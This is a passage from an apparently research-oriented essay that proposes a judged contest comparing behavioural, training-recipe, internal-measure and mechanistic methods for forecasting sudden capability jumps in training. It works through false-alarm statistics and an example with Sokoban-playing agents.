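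Whether mechanistic understanding is needed also depends on the developer's budget. With an unlimited budget, a developer could forecast any break in a training run by training an identical copy ahead of the original and testing only its behaviour. This wouldn't help if creating the more capable model were itself dangerous.

### A decisive experiment

The contest would have four teams. One would use behaviour, one the training recipe, one general internal measures and one a mechanistic account. Judges who were not on any team would run it as follows:

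1. Before the test runs begin, the judges choose the target ability and the score that counts as its arrival.
2. Each team fixes its alarm rule and deposits it with an outside body.
3. All teams get the same budget of computing power and researcher time.
4. The judges mix in blocked runs without telling the teams which they are.
5. The judges change the training recipe, and the teams apply their rules without retuning them.
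6. Each team forecasts whether a larger model will acquire the ability, and when, before its training begins.
7. The judges compare lead times at the same rate of false alarms.

Giving both teams an equal budget prevents an elaborate internal analysis from winning only because nobody tried very hard to improve the behavioural method. The behavioural team could use its share for repeated sampling, fine-tuning or small pilot runs. The judges would have to decide how to count past work, since reverse-engineering a mechanism may take years. They could reasonably divide that time across many models if the resulting measure works on all of them, but not if each new model needs a new analysis.

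Barez and colleagues describe a precedent for equal budgets in research on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular passage. That research compares forecasts from small finished models with forecasts from partly trained copies of the target model, and recommends how to divide a fixed amount of computing power. Missing a warning is much worse than a false alarm there, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a little computing power on a trial run. False alarms might be worse in other uses, so the judges should decide in advance how to weigh the two errors.

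Blocked runs are feasible beyond toy networks. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, reported by Barez and colleagues, researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. At least some blocked runs should also use training conditions that favor forming the suspected precursor without the ability, because Howe's first alarm failed in that situation.

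The mechanistic team may have its best chance of winning when the training recipe changes, because past trends are least useful then, as the smeared-key experiment showed. But a fair contest would let the behavioural team train a few small models with the new recipe, and it might find the same jump.

The larger model is a harder test because no team can inspect it in advance. The gap in scale should be large. Anwar and colleagues note that two evaluations of scaling laws for particular tasks went only to twice the scale used in the fit. They suggest adopting a stricter standard from other sciences, which counts a power law as useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude.

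### How often an alarm would be right

Even a monitor that does well in such a contest could give mostly false alarms in use, because breaks are rare. Suppose a break follows 1 in 50 checks, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of breaks but also sounds on 5 per cent of the checks that no break follows. In 10,000 checks there would be 200 breaks, of which it would catch 180. It would also give 490 false alarms on the other 9,800 checks. The share of alarms that were right would be

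180/(180 + 490) = 27 per cent

The same monitor looks very different when breaks are more or less common:

| How often a break occurs | Breaks caught in 10,000 checks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 checks | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 1 in 50 checks | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1 in 500 checks | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

A monitor whose alarms are right 27 per cent of the time could still be valuable if each alarm only led to a day of extra tests, but it would be hard to justify halting a training run every time. A check with no alarm would also lower the estimated chance of a break from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

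The judges must also say whether a false-alarm rate applies to each check or to a whole run. If a monitor checks a run 50 times, and each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 92 per cent.

Showing that an alarm has a low false-alarm rate takes many blocked runs. If the true rate per run is f, the chance that the alarm stays silent through 33 blocked runs is (1 − f)^33, which falls to 5 per cent when f is 8.7 per cent. An alarm with no false alarms in 33 runs could therefore still have a true rate of up to 8.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent takes 59 silent runs, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes 299. These figures assume that the blocked runs are independent and resemble the runs on which developers would use the alarm.

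### The same experiment for learned search

Small agents that play games like Sokoban would suit this contest, because researchers could train dozens of them. The judges could invent a game with unfamiliar rules and write levels in which the obvious first move causes trouble only much later. The event to forecast would be the first time an agent solved half of these levels in two evaluations in a row. An agent might also do that with good heuristics alone, so the judges would then edit its plans to check that it was comparing alternatives.

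The mechanistic team could base its alarm on the two kinds of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues identified, which extend a path or let one path suppress another. The behavioural team could count rare successes, give the agent extra thinking time, or fine-tune copies on a few difficult levels. The recipe team could fit an equation to pilot runs that vary the number of difficult levels in training.

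Some blocked runs could use only levels where the obvious move always works, which would give the agent no reason to compare plans. A harder test would use long, winding levels with only one possible route. An agent might then learn to extend a path without learning to choose between paths. If the alarm sounded for such an agent, it would be detecting path-building rather than search.

The judges could change the recipe by switching to a network whose activations don't line up with the board. The mechanistic team's measure might then stop working until the team had analysed a finished agent of the new kind. If so, the measure could not have warned of the first such agent that learned to search.

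In a made-up example, small agents extend a plan forward from a box by three squares per pass, so three passes cover 9 squares. A fitted trend predicts that a larger agent with six passes will cover 18. But the mechanistic team notices that weights for extending plans backward from the target are also forming, and getting stronger as agents grow. The team predicts that in the larger agent the forward and backward plans will meet and together cover 36 squares. If the agent then solved levels of that length, and neither the behavioural team's pilot runs nor the other teams' measures had pointed to this, only the mechanistic team would have anticipated the break.
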